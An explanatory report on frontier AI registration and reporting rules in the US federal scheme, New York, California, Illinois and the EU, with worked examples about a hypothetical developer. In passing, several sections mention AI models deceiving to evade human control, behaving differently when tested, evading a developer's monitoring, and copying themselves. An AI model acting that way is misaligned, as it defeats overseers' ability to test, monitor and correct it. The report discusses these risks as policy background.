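# What governments gain from frontier AI registration without the power to approve

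## What is frontier AI registration, and what is it meant to let a government see?

Frontier AI registration is a legal duty on developers of the most capable AI models to file specified facts about themselves or a model with a government. The government records the facts but approves nothing, so a developer can proceed after filing without waiting for an answer. The most basic version requires a company's name, address and a contact person. Fuller versions also require the company to report what it is training, how much hardware it is using, where the training takes place, and its start date.

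Proposals for such a duty appeared in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some reporting rules have followed, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). The usual reason for wanting a register is that a government hoping to oversee frontier development "first needs to know where and how this development is happening", as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, puts it.

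### Models, training runs and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The definition excludes a narrow system that only designs toxic molecules, however harmful its output, because more targeted law can deal with people who build such a system on purpose. The word "could" matters because nobody can list a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, and often not for some time afterwards. A rule that applied only to models of proven danger would therefore apply too late, so lawmakers need something they can measure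 earlier.

They usually measure the training run, the computation that produces the model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it can do. Engineers count this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

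The count is easy to work out in advance, which is much of its appeal. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company called Tern has 40,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 per second, so a run of 10^7 seconds (a little under four months) uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Tern's managers know this figure roughly before the run starts because they have had to budget for it, but they have no comparable way of knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

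A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP in a footnote, as a level perhaps above any model trained up to then, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, used the same number. Tern's run is twice that. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, because a developer with better data or a cleverer algorithm can reach the frontier with less of it. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead proposes attaching duties to a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set sum. The duties would then also cover matters beyond any single model, such as how the company guards its algorithmic secrets.

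### Registration, notification, reporting and licensing

People use these four words loosely, and a single statute may impose several of the duties, so it helps to consider how each one would apply to Tern separately.

Suppose first that Tern only has to register. It fills in a form with its legal name, a business number, an emergency phone number and perhaps a short description of its model. An official checks that the form is complete and adds it to the register. The office can fine Tern for a late or false form, but it can't reject a complete and accurate one, even if the model seems like a bad idea.

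Notification means telling the government about a specific event by a deadline. For example, a rule might require Tern to write to the government thirty days before it begins any training run above 10^26 FLOP. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a response to a White House request for information, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues asked for a roughly similar duty to report training runs above a threshold. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) describes the purpose of telling a government before a run starts as building "shared awareness and preparedness". The official learns the run's date and compute before there is a model to release or steal.

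Reporting is broader and continues for longer. Tern now supplies information at intervals or after specified events, such as new test results, a change in its security, or an accident. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* outlined a voluntary version, in which developers would give a government office their capability evaluations and compute figures before and during deployment. The office would then suggest actions to the relevant part of government.

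Under licensing, Tern cannot lawfully release the model until an authority approves its application. A stricter version requires approval before Tern can even train the model. Anderljung and colleagues discuss both. A licence to release resembles the approval of a new drug. A licence to train has fewer precedents, one being the special certificate that American law requires for test flights of experimental aircraft.

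You can tell which regime Tern is in by what happens if the official who has its file does nothing for six months. Tern can still train its model on schedule if it only has to register, notify or report, but it has to keep waiting if it needs a licence.

The distinction between registration and licensing is clear in law but may be less so in politics. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies at first only give notice of large training runs, later have to submit an argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually might need approval before starting, as with a rocket launch. People who suspect that registration is a first step toward licensing can point to at least this proposal.

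### What it would mean for a government to be aware

Registration filings are meant to give a government situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening in AI development, what it means and what is likely to follow. In AI safety, the phrase also refers to a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or in real use. That is a separate subject, but it matters for registration because a model that behaves differently when tested could make the test results its developer files unreliable.

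The division into what is happening, what it means and what follows comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* sets out her definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception of the elements in an environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status into the near future. Military and aviation researchers adopted it early. A pilot reads the altimeter (perception), realises that the aircraft is too low for the valley (comprehension), and works out where it will be in twenty seconds (projection).

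The pilot's three levels of awareness also apply to an official. She perceives that Tern exists and has been running 40,000 chips at a site in Nevada since 3 March. She comprehends what this means if she also knows that the run is five times larger than Tern's last one and that the earlier model already came close to the company's own limit for skill at cyberattacks. Her projection would be that Tern will probably have a model beyond that limit by autumn, and that whoever protects the electricity grid has until then to prepare.

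In Endsley's model of situation awareness, a bare register gets an official only to perception, and only of what the form covers. To get further, she needs other material, such as test results and older runs for comparison, and someone able to interpret it. A register that has collected entries for several years would supply some of the comparison. But the model is also a loop, in which an observer with a partial understanding goes back to look for new data, and a fixed form doesn't let her ask follow-up questions. This is presumably why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants government to be able to ask questions about frontier development as well as know where it is happening.

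The idea is also hard to apply to a state because researchers normally treat situation awareness as something in one person's head, while a government's knowledge is spread across many people. The review *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* found this focus on the individual in all but one of the papers it included. If Tern's notice sits in a database at one department and the people who plan for cyberattacks work at another, the government may know about the run in a legal sense while those planners do not. Endsley's levels are therefore an analogy when the observer is a state, but a useful one, because information can get stuck at each level.

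### From public data to a compulsory file

The case for registration grew out of an earlier proposal that did not include a register. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept taking governments by surprise, and that gathering experts ad hoc was too slow a way to learn about them. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had nothing similar for AI. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build a standing capacity to measure AI systems repeatedly, so that they could see changes over time.

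Their data came from public sources: research papers, scores on standard tests, and commercial systems that an official could try like any other customer. In a footnote, they said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information, though they allowed that firms might share some security matters in confidence. A government could use these data to check whether products complied with the law, decide where to direct research money, and compare its own industry with other countries'. It could also get early warning by tracking where large amounts of compute are in use. Language models become more capable as more computation goes into them, so this tracking might reveal which companies were likely to build highly capable systems.

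Whittlestone and Clark also insisted that government do the core of this work itself, because staff who measure AI systems learn about them and can then advise other departments. They said the plan was most likely to fail if a state set up a measurement body with no good connection to policymakers, which in Endsley's terms would give the state perception without comprehension.

The weak point was the reliance on published facts. A civil servant can estimate a model's training compute from the paper that describes it only if that paper exists and gives the details. Two years later, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative models. If that is right, an office that reads everything in the public domain will still miss the training runs that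 matter most, and a government would have to persuade companies to report them or require them to.

Anderljung and 23 colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks set out three building blocks for regulating frontier AI: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that give regulators visibility, and a means of making developers comply with the standards. Visibility here covers how developers build models, the models themselves and their applications. It can come from voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection, among other sources. Regulators would use the information mainly to decide which companies and activities to target, design rules that fit them, and later find out who is breaking those rules. Without it, they warn, officials may regulate the wrong targets or do harm by accident.

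The same paper argues for looking inside a company before it releases a model, because a government that first hears of the model on launch day hears too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development. Before release, a thief can take a model, and its developer may use it internally or test it with outside workers for some time. Models also spread quickly after release. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

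Anderljung and colleagues think governments could start working on visibility and standards right away. They do not claim that visibility is enough, and think governments could reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Registration can be built early in their scheme because it commits the state to little.

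Hadfield and her co-authors made that part a separate proposal. Each country would keep a confidential national registry of large AI models, with a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers would have to describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. In the United States, a secure office at the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. The government would learn who was building these models and who was responsible for their use, and could then enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. The registry's staff would form a "nucleus" of expertise for future policy.

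They also expected that most developers who registered would mean no harm, so failing to register would itself give the police a reason to look into a developer. This seems right for a company that hides on purpose, but less so for one that is careless or based abroad. It also assumes that someone can spot a large unregistered model by some means other than the register.

The proposal relies on customers for enforcement. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be unlawful, so a bank buying AI services would ask for proof of registration. A deceptive filing would lead at least to de-registration, which would make using the model illegal, and this power brings registration close to licensing. But the office could not reject a developer who files honestly, and for now Hadfield and colleagues propose no other substantive requirement for filing. They do call registration "an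 important foundational step" toward licensing, where policymakers later see a need for it.

The full design came a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield as an author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, give a registry four objectives: to monitor frontier AI, to help enforce rules, to make new rules possible and to build expertise in the public sector. A model would qualify if it passed any one of these marks:

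- 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word);
- 10^12 active parameters, that is, weights in use while the model runs;
- 10^23 FLOP, if its data or abilities lie mainly in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattack.

They set the general thresholds just above every model deployed before 2024, and they expected to keep adjusting them as better algorithms got more capability from the same compute.

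McKernon and colleagues explain the use of each line of the form. A legal name and address would let the state sue the developer, and emergency contact details would let it reach the developer quickly. Figures for compute and data would help it forecast what the next models may do. It matters whether the weights are public because a developer can cut off access to a closed model when a fault appears, but nobody can recall an open one. The developer would also describe its security, the results of its own tests, and the warning signs that would make it act after release. Developers would confirm or update all this twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department was proposing at the time, would create constant pressure for little extra safety information.

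They deliberately keep the registry separate from licensing, arguing that tests and standards for AI are too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence. They also deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But their list of what it could later make possible includes licensing, mandatory off switches and limits on who may use the strongest models, so a developer might understandably doubt the denial, even if it is sincere.

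They depart from the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* on timing. Under their proposal, developers register before public deployment, which may be months after the training run began. They argue that an earlier filing would be less reliable, since the developer could not yet report its test results, and would burden companies with paperwork for experiments that never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm before release, through theft or loss of control in testing, and they would like governments to see into development in the long run, but for now they judge the drawbacks too great. Tern could therefore finish its model and use it internally for half a year without having to register it.

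Much of the more recent argument is about that half-year. Companies now use their best models to automate AI research. Charnock and colleagues say these internal deployments face limited outside oversight, and they list what developers should disclose about a model's capabilities, its uses inside the company, the safeguards and who is in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, asks for regular, confidential federal visibility into the same activity. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The purpose has also shifted a little. In that paper, governments track capabilities to know when to restrain development, which presupposes that they can restrain it.

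The agreement among the four founding texts is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Whittlestone helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Hadfield's name is on three of the four, so they are closer to one argument that a circle of people worked out over three years than to four separate findings. Some of that circle also worked for or advised the companies concerned: Clark was at Anthropic, several of Anderljung's co-authors were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018. These ties may mean that people who knew the industry thought the burden bearable, but they don't make the expected benefits any more certain. The texts' case for those benefits relies heavily on comparison with drugs, chemicals, nuclear materials and other fields where registers are ordinary.

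Supporters of registration claim four benefits. Officials get early warning that an unusually large training run is under way, with time to prepare before the model is in use. An agency with few experts can assign them to the developers and models that matter most. When an incident happens, responders already know whom to call and which model is involved. Civil servants who handle the filings year after year acquire knowledge that otherwise stays inside the companies. The objection is that an agency with no power to refuse approval may learn of a dangerous model in time and still be unable to do anything about it.

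## What do current rules tell governments about who is training which models?

Each of the four benefits depends on what developers have to file. To follow frontier development, officials need to know who is training, which model, where, when, and how dangerous the result may be. No rule in force in late 2026 gives them all five. A federal scheme that lasted less than fifteen months came closer than any other American rule.

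### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most capable models and from owners of the largest computing clusters. (A cluster is a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together.) A later proposal from the department, in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, restates what companies had to report. Developers owed an account of:

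- their training activities, current and planned, and the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous.

The owner of a cluster had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The order called the models it covered dual-use foundation models. It defined them as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order also set numerical thresholds. A training run counted if it used more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A computing cluster counted if it could theoretically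 exceed 10^20 operations per second and its machines were in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The 2024 proposal raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre.

A cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run at perhaps half that speed or less, so a month is more realistic. Tern's 40,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second. Even if their theoretical maximum is double that, the cluster is well below the threshold. Tern would therefore have to report its training run but not its cluster, and Commerce would learn about the Nevada site only if it asked.

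An executive order can direct a department, but the department needs a statute to compel a private company to answer. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The Act authorises the government to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what the country's industrial base can do. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already used this power to survey other industries. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This was quick, but the survey went only to developers the bureau already knew about.

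Little public information exists about what companies reported. The Commerce Department announced in a press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. It gave no names or numbers. A month earlier, the bureau had estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and had noted that all or virtually all models in use fell below the compute threshold. An outsider can't tell from this how many companies reported or how much detail they gave. It is reasonable to believe that companies did report, because the survey was compulsory and the department had no obvious reason to invent the answers. But neither document describes a decision that anyone made differently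 because of the reports.

### The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed

The bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024. It would have replaced the one-off survey with a standing duty on companies to come forward themselves. Any "covered U.S. person" would have had to send notice. The term included American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the country.

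A company would first email the bureau a brief notice that it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a qualifying cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then send the company questions, which had to cover training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security, but could include others. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 more to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to respond to any request for clarification, so officials could ask follow-up questions that a fixed form would not allow.

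The proposal was weaker on timing. Notices were due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. Suppose Tern starts its run on 3 March. If its managers had decided on the run by mid-January, the bureau would hear of it 47 days ahead and might have full answers by the time training starts. If they decided a week after the January date, the notice would arrive on 15 April, 43 days into the run, and the answers a month or more after that. The run takes a little under four months, so the bureau would still know about the model before it was finished, but a two-month run could start and finish between two notice dates. Depending on when a company decides to train, the same rule could give the government half a year's warning or almost three months' delay.

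Once a company had filed a notice, it had to confirm that it had nothing further to report for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. This let officials tell whether a company had stopped training models or had only stopped reporting.

### Objections to the scheme, and its end

Some Republican politicians and business groups objected that the Defense Production Act is meant to get things made for the country's defence, and that the administration was using it to supervise a civilian technology. The bureau seems to have anticipated this in its proposal. It argued that makers of drones, missile launchers and signals equipment increasingly use AI and will want the most capable models, so the government must know how many such models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. This is fairly convincing for reliability and security, but less so for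 tests of whether a model can copy itself or help an amateur make a biological weapon. For those tests, the bureau argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use such models, and that the government may need to invest in countermeasures.

The Act defines national defence to include homeland security, which makes it broader than the critics' complaint implies. A one-off survey would probably have survived a legal challenge, because Commerce had been surveying industries under the same power for years. A permanent duty to report every quarter, with questions the bureau could add to at will, was more vulnerable to one, particularly after the Supreme Court told judges in June 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

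There were practical objections too. Officials would have held a list of where the country's largest clusters are and how companies guard their weights, which would be very useful to a spy. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it, although its draft had companies sending their notices by email. The reports would also have depended on the companies' own tests. Developers would have had to submit their red-teaming results, so officials would have learned little from a developer that had tested little.

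President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not finalised the quarterly rule by then and appears not to have done so since. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a president could order another survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. But federal officials got little more than a first data point for tracking trends, and a later survey can't recover the missing years.

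### New York's register

New York is the first American state to build a register of frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, is responsible for the Act's register.

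Only a large frontier developer has to register, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FLOP count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Section 1428, which the state publishes as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists what the company's disclosure statement must contain:

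- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must answer official inquiries.

Nothing on this list concerns a model. Tern would not have to report its 40,000 chips, its Nevada site, the start date or the name of the model it is training. A statement lasts two years unless the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially. Starting a training run changes none of those facts, so Tern could complete several runs under one filing.

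The part about owners is the most demanding. A private company must list everyone who holds five per cent or more, and everyone who held that much in the past five years. The state would learn, for instance, if a foreign government's fund had bought such a stake in a developer and later sold it. A company on the stock market has to list only owners of fifty per cent or more, and few listed companies have one. A developer that goes public will therefore tell New York less about its owners than it did before. The ownership rules are probably there because the register sits in a department that supervises banks and insurers. They have little to do with the facts about models that Hadfield and colleagues wanted a registry to hold.

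DIGIT might be able to ask for more information than the Act lists. Section 1428 says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act gives the office power to make rules. DIGIT could plausibly read these provisions as letting it add a question about training runs, but a company could also plausibly argue that the legislature meant its list to be complete.

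### Unlawful without a filing, but open to anyone who files

Section 1428 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of DIGIT's costs. The ban is meant to make companies file, although it is worded like a licensing law. The section doesn't include a step for DIGIT to approve or reject a developer, so after filing and paying, Tern can carry on even if nobody reads its statement.

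After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue that makes a company a large developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires. That wording seems broad enough to cover a missing disclosure statement, and the daily fine under section 1428 comes on top of any other penalty.

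It is still unclear how the state will use these powers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how it would proceed against a company that fails to register. The Act's drafting may also cause trouble, because the daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring.

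Embarrassment may do more than fines to make developers file. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so anyone can see who is missing. Unlike Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, the Act puts no duty on customers, but a bank that answers to the same department might well check the list before it signs a contract.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. News reports, including Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), from the small news blog Bot Mutiny, reported that two days after the launch the state had named no companies and the portal required a login. The blog is a weak source, but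 an empty public list is plausible seven weeks before the deadline. When the list appears, it will probably consist largely of companies already well known from business news.

Most of the developers that an official would be less likely to guess do not have to register. A young company with billions from investors and almost no sales can train a model above 10^26 FLOP without registering, because the requirement depends on revenue. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a basic report when it releases the model, as every frontier developer must. Universities in New York are exempt for academic research. The Act also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Tern must register because New Yorkers use its older models, but its new one in Nevada may fall outside the Act until somebody in New York can use it.

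### What New York, California and Illinois learn about danger

New York gets information about danger through other parts of the Act. Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the same kind of summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Apart from incident reports, these summaries are the only compulsory American filings from which officials can learn about a model before its release.

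The summaries may arrive months after a developer identifies a risk. The Department of Financial Services wants each one within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review (2026). Suppose Tern's safety team concludes on 2 January 2027 that a model its engineers already use could evade the company's monitoring. Unless something happens that counts as an incident, Tern doesn't have to tell DIGIT until 30 April, 118 days later. A developer can also propose a different schedule. In New York, DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas in California the developer only has to choose a reasonable one and tell the state in writing.

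The developer also decides what a summary contains. Neither statute requires it to name the model, give its compute, or explain how many copies are running and on what work. The duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a company that makes no assessments has nothing to report. New York partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its framework. A company could still write a framework that commits it to very little, but the public would be able to read it.

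Both states also require a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The reports are useful, but a developer can publish one on launch day, so officials may see it no earlier than the public. Using a model in-house doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer may also black out trade secrets and security details. It must keep the full version for five years, but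 the Act doesn't require it to send that version to the state.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent compliance audits. The audits matter because in New York and California, nearly everything the state reads about a model's danger comes from its developer. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but a compliance audit may not assess whether those were the right tests.

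When Hochul opened the portal, she also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will independently test AI systems for safety and security, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. But it can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The RAISE Act gives it no access to unreleased models, so its researchers may not find out that a model is dangerous until some weeks after millions of people have started to use it.

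### The European Union's two-week notice

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must show that the condition is met, which in practice means identifying the provider and the model and estimating the model's training compute.

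Because of those words about knowledge, the European notice could be due much earlier than any that American state law requires. Tern's run is twenty times the European threshold and passes it on the sixth day, after 5 × 10^5 seconds. But Tern's managers already knew when they approved the budget that the run would pass the threshold. If they approved it on 10 January, the natural reading is that the notice is due by 24 January, more than five weeks before the run begins. The preamble to the Act supports this reading. It says that companies allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will qualify. A cautious company might still argue that it knows nothing for certain until the run is under way, because runs fail and managers change plans.

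The Act has a larger gap for models that stay inside a company. Its duties apply to providers, meaning companies that place a model on the European market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own engineers can argue that it has not placed the model on any market and so does not have to give notice.

For models that do reach Europe, the Commission can learn much more than the notice contains. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the model's design, number of parameters, training time, compute and energy use, and hand it over on request. For models with systemic risk, they must also run evaluations, which American law doesn't generally require, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Companies that have signed the code of practice give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model around the time of release. None of this requires providers to say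 where a model was trained.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a provider up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European scheme therefore resembles registration only in that nobody has to wait for the Commission's permission. Unlike DIGIT, the Commission can intervene afterwards.

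### What American testers learn by agreement

Since Biden's order ended, the federal government has learned about frontier models mostly by asking developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2024 it had signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had finished testing one new model before its release, according to the Commerce Department.

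Such tests give officials evidence about danger that doesn't come from the developer, which is what compulsory filings are worst at supplying. Officials also learn that a particular model exists and is nearing release. But they may not learn how much compute went into the model or where the developer trained it, and they learn nothing about models that a developer prefers not to show or about developers that haven't signed a testing agreement. Companies can legally decline to take part.

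For some months in 2024, one Commerce bureau received compulsory reports about training plans and clusters, while the institute, in another part of the department, tested models by agreement. The compulsory reports ended when the order was revoked. Federal officials could still learn how dangerous some models were, but they had no way to find out who was about to train the next one.

### Who may read the filings, and what they cost

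Most of what companies file stays secret, and the rules differ in how far one office may share it with another. Under the Defense Production Act, Commerce could not publish or disclose what companies told it unless the president determined that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. For the summaries, the exemption cites the section of New York's Act on public frameworks instead of the section that requires the summaries. This looks like a mistake, and a journalist might challenge the exemption in court. DIGIT must also limit access to the summaries to staff with authority to see them.

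DIGIT may pass reports and summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general, but it doesn't have to send them to anyone. If a summary from Tern worried a reader in New York, the people who protect the electricity grid would hear of it only if that reader thought to tell them. From 2028, DIGIT will write an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Anonymity may be hard to keep, because the published list will have perhaps half a dozen companies on it. In Europe, the Commission must protect trade secrets, but it must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so outsiders should at least learn which models are on file.

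Secrecy makes developers more willing to be frank, and much of this information would help thieves if it were published. But secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether officials have understood what they received, or even read it. For example, nearly everything people outside government know about the federal scheme's results comes from one sentence in a press release.

Reporting is cheap by the industry's standards. The bureau estimated that its quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If there were fifteen companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. At $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $67,000 a year. Tern's run uses about 110 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $220 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so a year of reporting would add about 0.03 per cent. The bureau made the estimate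 in support of its own rule and may have been optimistic, but even ten times the cost would still be small. The estimate excludes the tests that a company would report on, which cost far more, although most large developers already run them.

New York's register adds a fee. Large developers must pay all of DIGIT's costs of administering the Act, in proportional shares, but the statute doesn't cap the shares or give a formula for them. If the office spent $10 million a year and ten companies registered, an equal split would cost each company $1 million, many times what it costs to fill in the form. In principle, a state could use such a fee to fund a larger and more expert office without spending its own money, though the companies would presumably object.

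The table shows what a government learns under each arrangement without making a further request. California and Illinois share a row because their laws are broadly similar.

| Arrangement | Who | Which model | Where | When | How dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers and owners of large clusters | Models above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones | Location of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Current and planned runs; every quarter under the proposed rule | The developer's own red-team results |
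| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts of large developers | Named at release | Company addresses, not training sites | On release day | Risk summaries at release; confidential quarterly summaries on internal use |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | No register in California; developers identify themselves when they publish or report | Named at release | Nothing about training sites | On release day | Developers' own assessments; Illinois adds independent compliance audits |
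| EU AI Act, Article 52 (Commission can enforce since August 2026) | Providers that place models on the EU market | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Nothing about training sites | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Little in the notice itself; signatories of the code send a safety report around release |
| CAISI's testing agreements (voluntary) | Developers that sign | Models that developers choose to submit | Nothing as a rule | Often before release | The government's own test results |

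## Can registration warn a government of a jump in capability?

Registration could give a government early warning because developers that use more compute have tended to get more capable models, and a large training run takes weeks or months. A government that hears of an unusually large run on the day it starts can prepare, before the model's release, for abilities that no earlier model had. Training still takes long enough to allow this, but compute has become a less reliable guide to capability since Hadfield and others proposed registers in 2023.

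### How much time a filing can buy

Suppose Tern's next cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, so assume that only 40 per cent of that capacity goes into training. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days.

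After the main run, developers post-train the model, teaching it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Suppose Tern spends 30 days on post-training and tests, lets its own engineers use the model for another 60 days, and releases it on day 235. How much warning officials get depends on when Tern has to file.

| When Tern files | Time before internal use | Time before release | What Tern can report |
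|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before training starts | 205 days | 265 days | Planned compute, site and dates |
| When the run passes 10^26 FLOP | 146 days | 206 days | Compute so far, and tests of the half-trained model if it runs any |
| 14 days before internal use | 14 days | 74 days | Tests of the nearly finished model |
| 14 days before release | None; use began 46 days earlier | 14 days | Full test results and experience from internal use |

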